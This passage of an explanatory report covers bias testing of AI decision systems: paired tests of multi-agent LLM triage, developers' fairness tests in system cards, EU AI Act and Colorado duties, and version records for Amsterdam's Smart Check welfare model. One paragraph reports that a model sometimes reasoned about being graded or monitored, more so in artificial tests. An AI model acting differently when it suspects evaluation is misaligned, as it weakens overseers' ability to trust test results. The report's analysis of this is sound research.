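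Discussion can also remove the evidence of disagreement. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version of the patient as more urgent than the White version, while the other two rated both the same. After one round of discussion, those two had joined the majority, and the final record was unanimous.

Testing a model alone misses anything that arises only in the team. When Wang and colleagues varied the patient's sex instead of race, Qwen3's independent answers showed no gap between men and women. In the hub layout, the recommendation for a scan shifted in ten cases during the first round, each time in favour of men, but the team's final decisions showed no gap. This was an exploratory finding in one model. The shift is hard to call a harm if patients received the same care, but it would matter if clinicians read the discussion as well as the decision.

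Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the text it read, did not work. The gap changed by no more than about 0.02 because the five answers that step combined already contained the bias. Warning every copy about stereotypes enlarged the gap in 17 of the 20 set-ups. Removing race from the text that every copy read did work, because it made the versions identical, and it had little effect on accuracy. In real records, other details may still reveal a patient's race.

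For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose giving each copy a different version of the patient, so that the copies compare the versions in their discussion. When every copy read all the others, this cut the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions by 67% to 94%. These figures describe disagreement within the team, which makes only one decision per patient, so they are not directly comparable with the other results.

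An organisation that uses a team should therefore run the whole team with each version of the model and compare the final decisions. If it only certifies the model once and then builds a team from it, it has not tested the system that patients encounter.

### What developers test themselves

The tests described so far concern people whom a model judges. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT treats some of its own users differently from others. The researchers point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. A chatbot may have a user's first name because it asks for it or has stored it from an earlier conversation.

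The study covered six models and millions of interactions, with 66 kinds of task and names associated with two genders and four races. The researchers varied the user's name and had another language model compare the answers and look for harmful stereotypes. Human raters' judgments supported the comparison model's judgments. Using a model also limits how many private conversations people have to read, which is important when a company studies real chats. The answers varied statistically with the name. Outside auditors would find it hard to repeat such a study because, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, they can often only send a system inputs and read its outputs.

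OpenAI now uses a smaller version of this test before releasing a model. The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, describes conversations in which a user gives a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates the answers for harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because they had produced a lot of bias in an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias users will encounter.

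That estimate is rough because a newer model may do well on requests that exposed an older model's weaknesses and still show bias on others. Dividing by ten would then understate the bias. A fresh sample of real requests would give a better estimate. The test as described also compares only male and female names, although the 2024 study included race, and it does not measure how the model judges job applicants or patients.

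Other developers choose different tests, so results are hard to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 performed much like its earlier models on bias and integrity. Its listed tests cover political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. A customer who wants to screen job applicants can't learn from either company's tests whether the model will favour some of them.

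Developers' own results also go out of date. In August 2026, weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI published another safety document for updates to the model. It explains that OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use the model that way. An organisation that uses a higher setting can't assume that the results apply to its own use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its scores for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. Someone comparing two cards could therefore find different scores for the same model name, and would need a version record to know why.

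### Other languages and countries

Bias tests built for one country may not cover the groups that face discrimination in another. Facchini included Kurdish and Roma names for this reason, pairing politically dominant groups with groups that a research database lists as powerless or discriminated against. The study also found that in 2025, GPT-4.1 invested less in founders who had studied in Britain than in those who had studied in the United States, and less still in those who had studied in China. A test that used only American universities would not have revealed these differences.

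Testing in another language takes more than translating the files. Translation changes the wording, which might itself cause a difference between the English and Turkish answers. It is safer to run a complete paired test in each language and compare the gaps between groups. Even then, the signals of gender may differ. Facchini used pronouns and first names to indicate gender, but Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, so a Turkish version would depend on the names alone.

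Paired tests can reveal only the biases that someone thought to test for. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail, can uncover others if the participants know the relevant culture. Singapore has held a multicultural red-teaming exercise. Because participants search for failures, the number they find does not show how often ordinary users will encounter one. But testers can turn each failure into a set of paired files and measure how often the model repeats it.

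### Whether invented files predict real bias

Raman and colleagues treat tests of a model on its own as preliminary, because harm may take a different form once people and organisations use the output. The results could overestimate or underestimate that harm.

Invented test files may exaggerate bias because they contain little besides the details being tested. In Facchini's test, founders pitching the same business differed only in name, pronouns and university, so these details had more influence than they might in a long application with accounts and references. Facchini cites research showing that differences in how models treat names depend on how much other information the prompt contains. Developers also raise the measured rate of bias when they deliberately choose difficult requests, as OpenAI does.

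But a model may also behave better in a test than in use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, very rarely in simulations of real use and significantly more often in some artificial tests. Those tests concerned matters such as honesty, so the result does not prove that models recognise bias tests, though a file that looks invented makes a test easier to recognise. The choice of measure can also hide bias. In an experiment by Botelho and Wang that Facchini describes, GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but were no more likely to rank them first. A test that counted only last places would have missed the second result.

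Using real files reduces these problems. Wang and colleagues started from real patients' records, though they shortened them. An organisation could go further during a silent trial by copying each incoming file, changing only the name or group word, and running both versions. The name would then appear alongside as much other information as it will in use, and the model would be less likely to treat the case as a test. The organisation would need permission to process people's data this way, and it would still have to compare selection rates between real groups to find bias that arises indirectly through details such as career gaps or postcodes.

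Such a trial could work even for a small organisation. With 1,000 real cases and the rates in the typical triage set-up described above, the model would rate the Black version more urgent in about 64 pairs and the White version more urgent in about 17. A split this uneven would almost never arise by chance. The same average difference of 4.7 percentage points would be much less conclusive between two separate groups of 500 patients. If the model marked about half of the patients as urgent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

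## What European Union law requires before and after release

Most of the organisations described so far decided for themselves what to test and whether to keep testing. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will make much of this testing mandatory. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. A company that sells a high-risk system will have to test it before release and monitor it afterwards, but it will choose its own measures and limits and, in most cases, judge the results itself.

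Suppose a company sells a city the screening tool from the invented benefits office example, and the city uses it to decide which applications need further checks. The Act calls the company the provider and the city the deployer. A city that builds its own tool, as Amsterdam did, is both. The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits, along with hiring software.

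### Which rules apply today

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, bans on certain practices, and a duty to train staff in AI (softened in 2026) |
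| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles on monitoring and incidents, though they bind nobody yet |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission's deadline for a monitoring template |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
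| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The third row is easy to misread. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu correctly gives 2 August 2026 as the formal start of incident reporting. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On the most natural reading, the company does not have to report incidents under Article 73 before then.

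Even the December date covers fewer systems than it seems to. If the company sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply, because its customers are public authorities. A hiring tool first sold that day never has to comply unless its design changes significantly, even if its maker keeps selling new copies. This gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a new one would be fairer.

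### Testing against limits the company sets

Before release, the company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Article 9*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Amsterdam set no such threshold before its pilot.

The Act doesn't name a measure or a limit. If the company allows a gap of up to three percentage points between groups, the tool in the invented office passes on the false positive share (10% against 12%) but fails on the false positive rate (20% against 15%), the false negative rate (20% against 40%) and the false discovery rate (20% against 50%). A company that had seen these figures in early trials could choose the one measure its tool passes.

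It would still have to document the testing. The technical file must describe the metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and contain dated and signed test reports. National authorities can demand the file, and the city must receive instructions that give results for specific groups "when appropriate".

### Bias in the data, and sensitive traits

*Article 10* also requires the company to state what its training and test data are supposed to measure and to check them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. For the benefits tool, the company must write down its assumption that investigators' findings show which applications really had a problem. The developers of the care-management algorithm would have had to write that they used medical cost as a measure of illness. Reviewers can then challenge these assumptions, although they may still miss the flaws.

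The Act also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Davenport convenes one of the working groups that draft the European standards. Amsterdam's training cases might have failed the Act's requirement because they differed so much from ordinary applications.

The company needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently. European data protection law generally forbids using such "special categories" of data, which also include health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on that list, so Amsterdam could test for bias related to those more easily.

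Article 4a of the Act makes a narrow exception for bias checks. The company may use sensitive data only if strictly necessary and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must replace names with codes, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

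These conditions protect applicants but make repeated testing harder. After correcting a bias, the company has to delete the data it would need to check whether the bias has returned, and must justify collecting them again. The company also cannot simply give outside auditors a copy, so the auditors would have to rely on the company to run their tests, as the journalists in Amsterdam relied on the city.

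Before July 2026, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, reasoning that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a tool. The extension allows the city to run its own check but does not require it to. Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the test of strict necessity (National Law Review, 2026), and the final text keeps it.

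### Trials on real applicants

The company can test on stored applications without special approval under the Act. To run a trial in real conditions before release, it must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and get its approval. The trial may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's outputs. Applicants must give documented consent beforehand, so Amsterdam's opt-out notice would not have been enough.

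Requiring consent protects applicants but can distort a trial's results. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applications have a problem, and the tool catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. In normal use it would make 1,200 correct flags and 1,200 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 50%. If a quarter of the applicants with a problem and half of the others agree to take part in the trial, the tool will make 300 correct flags and 600 wrong ones. The false discovery rate rises to 67%, although the tool is the same. If willingness to take part also differs between ethnic groups, the trial could hide a gap between them that exists in normal use, or create a false one.

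### The company's declaration and the city's assessment

After testing, the company checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. The European Parliament and Council note that outside assessors currently have a role in only one group of Annex III uses, biometric systems such as face recognition. No independent body has to examine the benefits tool before the city uses it, whereas New York's law requires an outside auditor for hiring tools.

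The city must then assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. It must describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the outputs, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The city doesn't have to include error rates or consult benefit claimants. The 2026 amendments let it reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work but could encourage copying.

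The duty to make this assessment falls mainly on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that uses a high-risk tool to screen applicants does not have to make one.

### Monitoring and logs

After release, the company must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it remains in use, following a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* sets out this duty, and *Recital 155* gives its purpose as letting companies learn from experience and correct faults in time. The article does not specify which subgroups to check, how often to check them or what limit would trigger action. The monitoring only has to show whether the tool still meets the requirements it met at release, so a company whose bias testing was weak can continue with equally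 weak monitoring.

The Commission was supposed to impose a binding template for these plans by February 2026. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Companies gain flexibility, but their monitoring results will be harder to compare.

Providers are exempt from having to collect sensitive operational data from law enforcement, so a company that supplies face recognition to police may never learn which matches were wrong.

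The tool must also log its operation automatically, and the company and the city must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs can be too little to detect bias. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10% of all applicants in one group and 12% in another. By the formula used earlier for hospitals, the city needs about 3,840 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each group submits 200 a month, that requires about 19 months of records. The city should therefore keep at least the scores, outcomes and group totals for longer than six months, where data protection law allows.

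A change to the tool can require a new assessment if it is what the Act calls a "substantial modification". Changes that the company planned and documented at the start do not count. If the company documented an adjustable threshold, the city could lower it without requiring new tests, despite the effect such a change had on British police searches.

If the company built its tool on a rented language model, it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier that secures the information and technical access it needs to comply. Including advance notice of model changes would be sensible, though the Act does not list it.

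### Reporting serious incidents

The city must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to believe the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the company and the authority and stop using the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the company immediately, and then the authority.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, including unlawful discrimination. The company normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, lists shorter limits of ten days when someone has died and two days for widespread or severe incidents.

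These deadlines suit events that people notice on the day they happen, but bias usually becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. Suppose caseworkers complain in March that the tool flags too many single mothers, an analyst finds a gap in June, and lawyers conclude in September that it is unlawful. The company could argue that it became aware only in September. A company that never compares groups may never become aware at all, so the reporting duty depends on how well the company monitors for bias.

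In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply these rules (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), which ran until 7 November, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The final guidance would be most useful if it specified when a statistical warning counts as awareness.

### Unfinished standards

Much of the detail the Act leaves out should come from harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request.

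The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, including the draft standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Until the bias standard is ready, the company has no agreed European method for choosing subgroups or measures.

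European standards affect people who have little say in their content. Standards committees work for years, and a software company can pay an employee to attend far more easily than a group of benefit claimants can. The Act calls for balanced representation, but consumer groups and trade unions that take part at European level do not have the votes that national standards bodies have. Benefit claimants influenced the design of Amsterdam's model, but they would find it much harder to change a choice written into a European standard.

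### Whether the law asks too little or too much

The Act's main weakness for the benefits tool is self-assessment. The company that gains from selling the tool also chooses the test and decides whether the tool has passed. Authorities can inspect the file later and impose fines, but they have to find the problem first, and New York's experience suggests that they will find few problems if they rely on complaints.

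Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues, by contrast, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo regards the 2026 changes as largely cosmetic and a way to buy time. The European Parliament and Council also accept that compliance is more burdensome than expected, and now let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical file. The objection that compliance is too burdensome is strongest against outside assessment of every system and much weaker against comparing error rates by group, which takes little extra work once a company has the test results and the group data.

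There are better reasons not to set one fairness limit for all uses. The most harmful kind of error differs between benefits checks and hiring, and a fixed limit ignores sample size. Ferrara shows that a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real differences in large ones. In the invented office, with 200 claims, a five-point gap in the false positive rate would arise by chance almost half the time. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and identify where there is too little data to decide.

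A standard could avoid both problems by specifying, for each type of use, which measures to report and how many cases a test needs. That would stop companies from picking the most flattering measure, and hospitals and employers would not have to meet the same number.

Equality law already applies, regardless of what the AI Act leaves out. Its rules on indirect discrimination resemble the US rules on disparate impact, and they let courts weigh the circumstances, which a fixed limit would not allow. The 2026 amendments help equality bodies use equality law by letting them obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority.

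The EU's directive on racial equality covers social security but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, the trait with the largest measured gap in Amsterdam. A claimant would probably have to show that this gap amounted to ethnic discrimination, or rely on other law. Equality law also mostly provides remedies after harm has occurred, and a claimant needs evidence that perhaps only the company or the city has.

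### Colorado's different starting point

The law Colorado passed in May 2024 was organized around the harm rather than the product. It required developers and deployers to protect residents from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, in fields such as employment, housing and health care. Deployers had to assess the impact of their systems, with no blanket exemption for private employers. People who received an adverse decision could learn the reasons, correct their data and appeal. Companies had 90 days to report discrimination to the state's attorney general, compared with the EU's usual 15.

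Like the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law set no numerical limit for bias and did not require an independent audit. It also exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments. Its start date also changed when lawmakers postponed it in August 2025 from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, the AI company xAI asked a court to block the law, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to free speech.

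## Public records of tests, version by version

National authorities can demand the test reports that the EU's AI Act requires, but benefit claimants, journalists and researchers mostly have to rely on what organisations choose to publish. Public records of AI systems usually explain what a system is for, but they often leave out how it performed and which version the results describe. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's register omits both, and still contains claims the city made before the pilot.

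### What a reader needs to check a result

Without the number of people in each group, readers can't tell whether a gap between two percentages is real or due to chance. Smart Check's original model wrongly flagged 13.70% of Dutch applicants and 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants. If each group had 200 people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in four. With 2,000 people in each group, it would do so about one time in 2,000.

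To repeat a test, a reader needs not only the counts but also the same model, threshold, test cases and labels, or someone who has them and is willing to rerun the test. To decide whether the result applies elsewhere, the reader also needs to know what period the cases come from and how the testers selected them.

Test results that don't name the version tested soon become misleading. Smart Check's bias by nationality reversed between the original model and the pilot, so without the version, someone could cite its results to claim bias against either group. Providers of rented language models can replace a model without changing its name, so even a name and a date may not identify the version tested.

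### From model cards to government registers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany each released model. A model card gives much of what a reader needs: the model's version and date, its intended uses, the test data, the decision threshold, and results for each group and for combinations of groups. But a card describes one model at one time, and if the developer overwrites it after an update, the old results disappear.

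*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) addressed this for systems that keep learning from the responses they receive. It proposed a document that developers update throughout a system's life, with a log of changes and a list of events that should prompt an update. Developers of large language models now publish system cards, which cover a product's safeguards as well as the model. These are usually tied to a release, so, like model cards, they become outdated when the product changes.

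Developers often leave test results out of model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were the least complete.

Governments have built registers of the algorithms they use. The Dutch register is one of the largest, with over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). But members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, worried that it was filling up too slowly, and passed or proposed several motions in response. Ministries then promised a deadline for registering the high-risk AI systems they use.

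Even a complete Dutch register would contain few test results. Its form follows the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), a consultation version of the interior ministry's guide. The form has fields for an algorithm's purpose, data, risks and human oversight, but none for its error rates or its version. The one version number it records is for the form itself. According to the guide, no law yet obliges organisations to fill in the fields, and they need not list algorithms that are still in development or out of use. An organisation can therefore remove an entry when a system fails, which would leave the public with a record of mainly successes.

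Many entries are incomplete even by this standard. On the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page, the city has left the impact assessment field empty for at least ten algorithms it classes as "impactful". Four of them are in use, including a tool that compares faces when people register with the city. Someone may have assessed these algorithms, but readers have no assessment to check.

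Getting records directly from an organisation can be slow. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments under the freedom of information law, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision. Amsterdam, however, complied immediately when Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents in 2023.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, includes fields for the model's version and performance, among other details. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025.

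### The register entry for Smart Check

Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the Algorithm Register in spring 2023, shortly before the pilot. The register now lists it as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. But according to the text, the pilot is still under way, and the city will decide once it ends whether the new way of working is better. The text doesn't include the pilot's results or the decision to stop.

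The city states twice in the entry that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality. The claim was defensible when the city made it, because the reweighted model had done well in tests by nationality. It became misleading after the pilot, when the bias reappeared against other groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not determine in its final evaluation whether the model had a discriminatory effect, but the register still carries the older, more favourable claim.

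The wording would have been hard to check even in 2023. "Almost all" implies that the model did worse on at least one characteristic, but the entry doesn't name it or give any error rates, group sizes or threshold. The field for how the algorithm works should describe its inputs, operation and outputs, but the city used it to repeat the model's advantages. The entry also gives the pilot's dates as April to July 2023, which match neither of the other published accounts.

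The city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project. It edited more than fifty of its entries within about nine days that month, which suggests a general update rather than a review of Smart Check. The entry does not show what changed. The city could have removed the entry, and keeping it at least shows that the project existed.

The English text is a machine translation labelled as possibly containing errors, so the Dutch text is a better basis for settling disputes about exact wording. Readers can look for earlier versions in a government web archive that goes back to 25 January 2023, according to the Algorithm Register's *Archive* page. That is before the city submitted the entry. The archive may have gaps, since archiving was working properly "again" according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* for March 2024. The notes also describe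 a version history that lets editors see who last edited an entry and restore earlier drafts. A public history of the published text would save readers from comparing archived pages by eye.

### The fields of a version record

A version record is a dated entry that links a test result to the exact model, settings and population tested. Each new test or important change gets a new entry, and earlier entries stay visible.

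Each entry should start with the model, the test date and the threshold. It should then describe the population and give the number of people in each group and the number flagged. The results should include the chosen measures for each group, the baseline if there is one, and a confidence interval. NIST recommends documenting measures that a team considered but did not use, and risks that it decided not to measure. For Smart Check, a list of the groups tested would have shown that parenthood was missing.

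The record should name the testers and describe their access to the system. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that internal testers may have a conflict of interest and outside testers may lack important data. The remaining fields cover changes since the last entry, known complaints, the decision taken and the events that would require a new test. An entry should also give its publication date next to the test date, so that readers can see any delay. British police chiefs had their face recognition test results for more than a year before the public did.

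These entries reconstruct what a version record for Smart Check could have contained, using the accounts published by the city and the journalists. "Missing" marks details these accounts do not give.

| Field | Original model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test date | May 2022 | Missing | Spring and summer 2023 (accounts differ) |
| Threshold | 0.56, version unclear | 0.56, version unclear | 0.56, version unclear |
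| Population | Applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | Unclear | 1,582 live applications, 408 flagged |
| People in each group | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30%), men (by 14%) | Men; Dutch and non-Dutch about equal | Dutch applicants, women (by 22%) |
| Confidence intervals | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Tested by | City; journalists checked later | City; journalists checked later | City; journalists checked later |
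| Change since last entry | First entry | Training data reweighted by nationality | Outputs now affect applicants |
| Known objections | Participation Council asked the city to stop | De Zwart warned about combinations of traits | De Zwart advised the city to stop |
| Decision | Reduce the bias first | Start the pilot | Stop the project |
| Re-audit triggers | Missing | Missing | Any plan to revive the model |

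The journalists' online data files may contain some of the missing counts, but the register entry doesn't link to them. Even with its gaps, the table would have given readers more information about the model's fairness than the register does. Compiling it would also have taken the city little work, because staff had already produced most of the information.

### Deciding in advance which changes need new tests

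Testing everything again after each small update would be expensive, and some organisations would respond by never updating. Testing only after major changes is likely to cause disputes about what counts as major. Since December 2022, US law has let medical device makers avoid these problems by asking the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. They can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, provided that they follow the plan.

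In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will make and test them, including the data it will use and the results that count as a pass. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If a change fails its tests, the company cannot use the plan to release it.

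A similar plan for Smart Check might have looked like this (the limits are invented).

| Change | In the plan? | Required before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer cases with the same features and labels | Yes | All group tests, on recent applications |
| Raising the threshold to at most 0.70 | Yes | Each group's error rates at the new threshold |
| Lowering the threshold | No | New review |
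| Adding a feature, such as postcode | No | New review |
| Screening people who already receive benefits | No | New review, starting with a trial without consequences |

The rule for passing matters as much as the list of changes. "No statistically significant gap" is a poor rule because a test with fewer cases is easier to pass. A better rule requires evidence that the gap is small. Suppose the city allowed a gap of up to five percentage points in the false positive share and required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within that limit. Under the assumptions used earlier for the pilot, the model wrongly flagged 112 of 791 women and 92 of 791 men, a gap of 2.5 points with an interval from −0.8 to 5.8. The model would pass the first rule because the interval includes zero, but fail the second because the true gap could be more than five points. The city would then have to collect more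 cases before going ahead.

The FDA's approach depends on an outside body reviewing the plan. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves companies to judge their own plans, so a company could write one broad enough to cover almost anything. If the company published its plan and added an entry to the version record after each planned change, outsiders could at least see how it used that freedom.

### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

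A detailed record can still mislead if the developer chose what to report after seeing the results. For example, someone defending Smart Check's original model could have reported only the false discovery rate, the one published measure on which Dutch applicants fared worse.

Chance makes it easier for a developer to choose a reassuring result to publish. Suppose a system treats two groups differently on five measures, and a test has an 80% chance of detecting each gap. If the results are independent, the chance of detecting all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. In the other two-thirds of cases, the test misses at least one gap, which gives the developer a reassuring result to publish. Measures calculated from the same people are related, so the chance of missing at least one gap would usually be lower than two-thirds, but the developer could still be tempted to publish only the reassuring results.

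Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before they enrol the first patient. Before testing an AI system, an organisation could likewise register the model version, groups, main measure, sample size and threshold for action, with a date it cannot alter. Readers could then compare the plan with the published results and ask about anything missing. They could also see when a registered test had no published results.

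Registration works best when the data do not yet exist. A developer can privately run a test on stored cases, see the results and then register a plan that suits them, which it cannot do with next month's applications in a silent trial. A paired test of a language model is also easy to run privately before registering, since it may take only an hour. An outside tester can prevent this by supplying files that the developer hasn't seen, as NIST does with photographs in its face recognition programme.

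A registered plan should leave testers free to look at other groups, as the journalists did when they asked for Smart Check's results for parents. Testers should label such findings as unplanned and then register a test of the new group on fresh cases.

### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Detailed records can expose individuals, and publishing version by version adds another risk because readers can compare versions. Suppose a running total shows 14 wrongly flagged people in a small group in March and 15 in April. A neighbour who knows that only one member of the group applied in April can work out that the city investigated that person. Hiding small counts may not help if readers can recover them by subtraction. If an entry shows 408 flags, 250 for men and 150 for women, readers can work out that the other eight were for people in neither category.

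An organisation can reduce the risk by publishing separate totals for longer periods, rounding them and merging very small groups. Merging can hide errors in the small groups. A regulator or statistics office could therefore hold the exact counts, add them up over several periods and publish a separate result for each group once it is large enough.

The trade secrets objection is weaker for results than for code. Error rates by group may embarrass a vendor or help someone bring a discrimination claim, but they don't show competitors how the model calculates its scores. Public bodies have the most leverage before they buy a system, so they could write terms like those of the pymetrics study into the contract, allowing the vendor to remove confidential information but not to block findings.

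An applicant who knew exactly how much each answer raised a Smart Check score might adjust their answers to evade the system. But the register already lists the kinds of data the model used, such as assets, income and housing, and investigators could check many of these against other records. Results by group and version give an applicant almost nothing to exploit. A city could therefore publish those results and the kinds of data used, but let only authorised testers see exactly how each answer affects the score.

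Raman and colleagues add that publication can do harm if it reveals sensitive information, and that it doesn't guarantee anyone will act. They also say disclosure duties shouldn't overburden smaller organisations. A small employer that uses a vendor's tool could reasonably link to the vendor's record and add only its own threshold, applicants and results.

### Access for outside researchers

Researchers sometimes need more information than a public record can safely contain. Lighthouse Reports suggests that its arrangement with Amsterdam, in which city staff ran the journalists' tests, could become a template for auditing public algorithms, though the arrangement took a lot of time. A regulator or university could instead host the data in a secure facility, where approved researchers run the tests themselves and take out only totals.

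Either arrangement works only if the organisation has stored each model version with its test cases and settings, which Amsterdam had not fully done. An organisation can also publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so researchers can confirm a year later that they have the same file.

A hash identifies the stored model but can't show that staff used that model on real cases. Researchers can check this by running a random sample of past applications from the logs through the stored copy and comparing the scores with those the live system recorded. For a model like Smart Check, which gives the same score to the same inputs, any difference means that the model, the settings or the data were not what the record describes. With a language model, researchers would have to compare averages over repeated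 runs. An organisation that rents its model usually can't store a copy, so it would have to repeat the original test on whatever version the provider now offers.

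## Whose experience should guide monitoring

Someone has to decide which groups to test before a version record can list them. Amsterdam's staff never checked whether Smart Check treated parents differently, and this became known only because journalists asked. Welfare recipients, caseworkers, statisticians and elected councillors know different things, and might each have chosen different groups. There are good arguments for listening to all of them.

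### What each group is placed to see

People subject to a decision know what happened after it. A file may record only that an investigation found nothing, while the applicant remembers paying the rent late during it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that delays, paperwork and appeals should count as part of a system's performance, and that affected people should influence its objectives before release. They base this on fairness as well as on what affected people know, since these people bear the consequences of its errors.

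In December 2021, a municipal committee in Rotterdam discussed a "Black Book of Welfare Abuses" that collected recipients' bad experiences with the benefits system. Kersing (2026) reports that the committee invited five recipients to speak. One of them, Mrs Ceylan, compared benefits to "a trap you fall into". But each person sees only their own case and can't tell whether it is typical. Someone whom hiring software rejected, or whose photograph came up in a police search, may not even know there is anything to report.

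Frontline staff see many cases and can compare the system's output with the file. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. Grouping the comments by topic revealed types of error that could endanger patients. But staff have their own biases, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers. They may also hesitate to criticise their employer. Gemeente Amsterdam's letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes an outside inquiry into the city's welfare department that began with an anonymous email about racism.

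Experts can find problems that no individual could. No patient could compare scores with other patients, so it took researchers with thousands of health records to discover that an algorithm used cost in place of medical need. A standing group of academic experts, the Algoritmeadviesraad, advises Rotterdam on algorithms. But experts often answer only the question they are given. Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check, according to Pulitzer Center, while de Zwart, also an expert, thought the whole idea was wrong.

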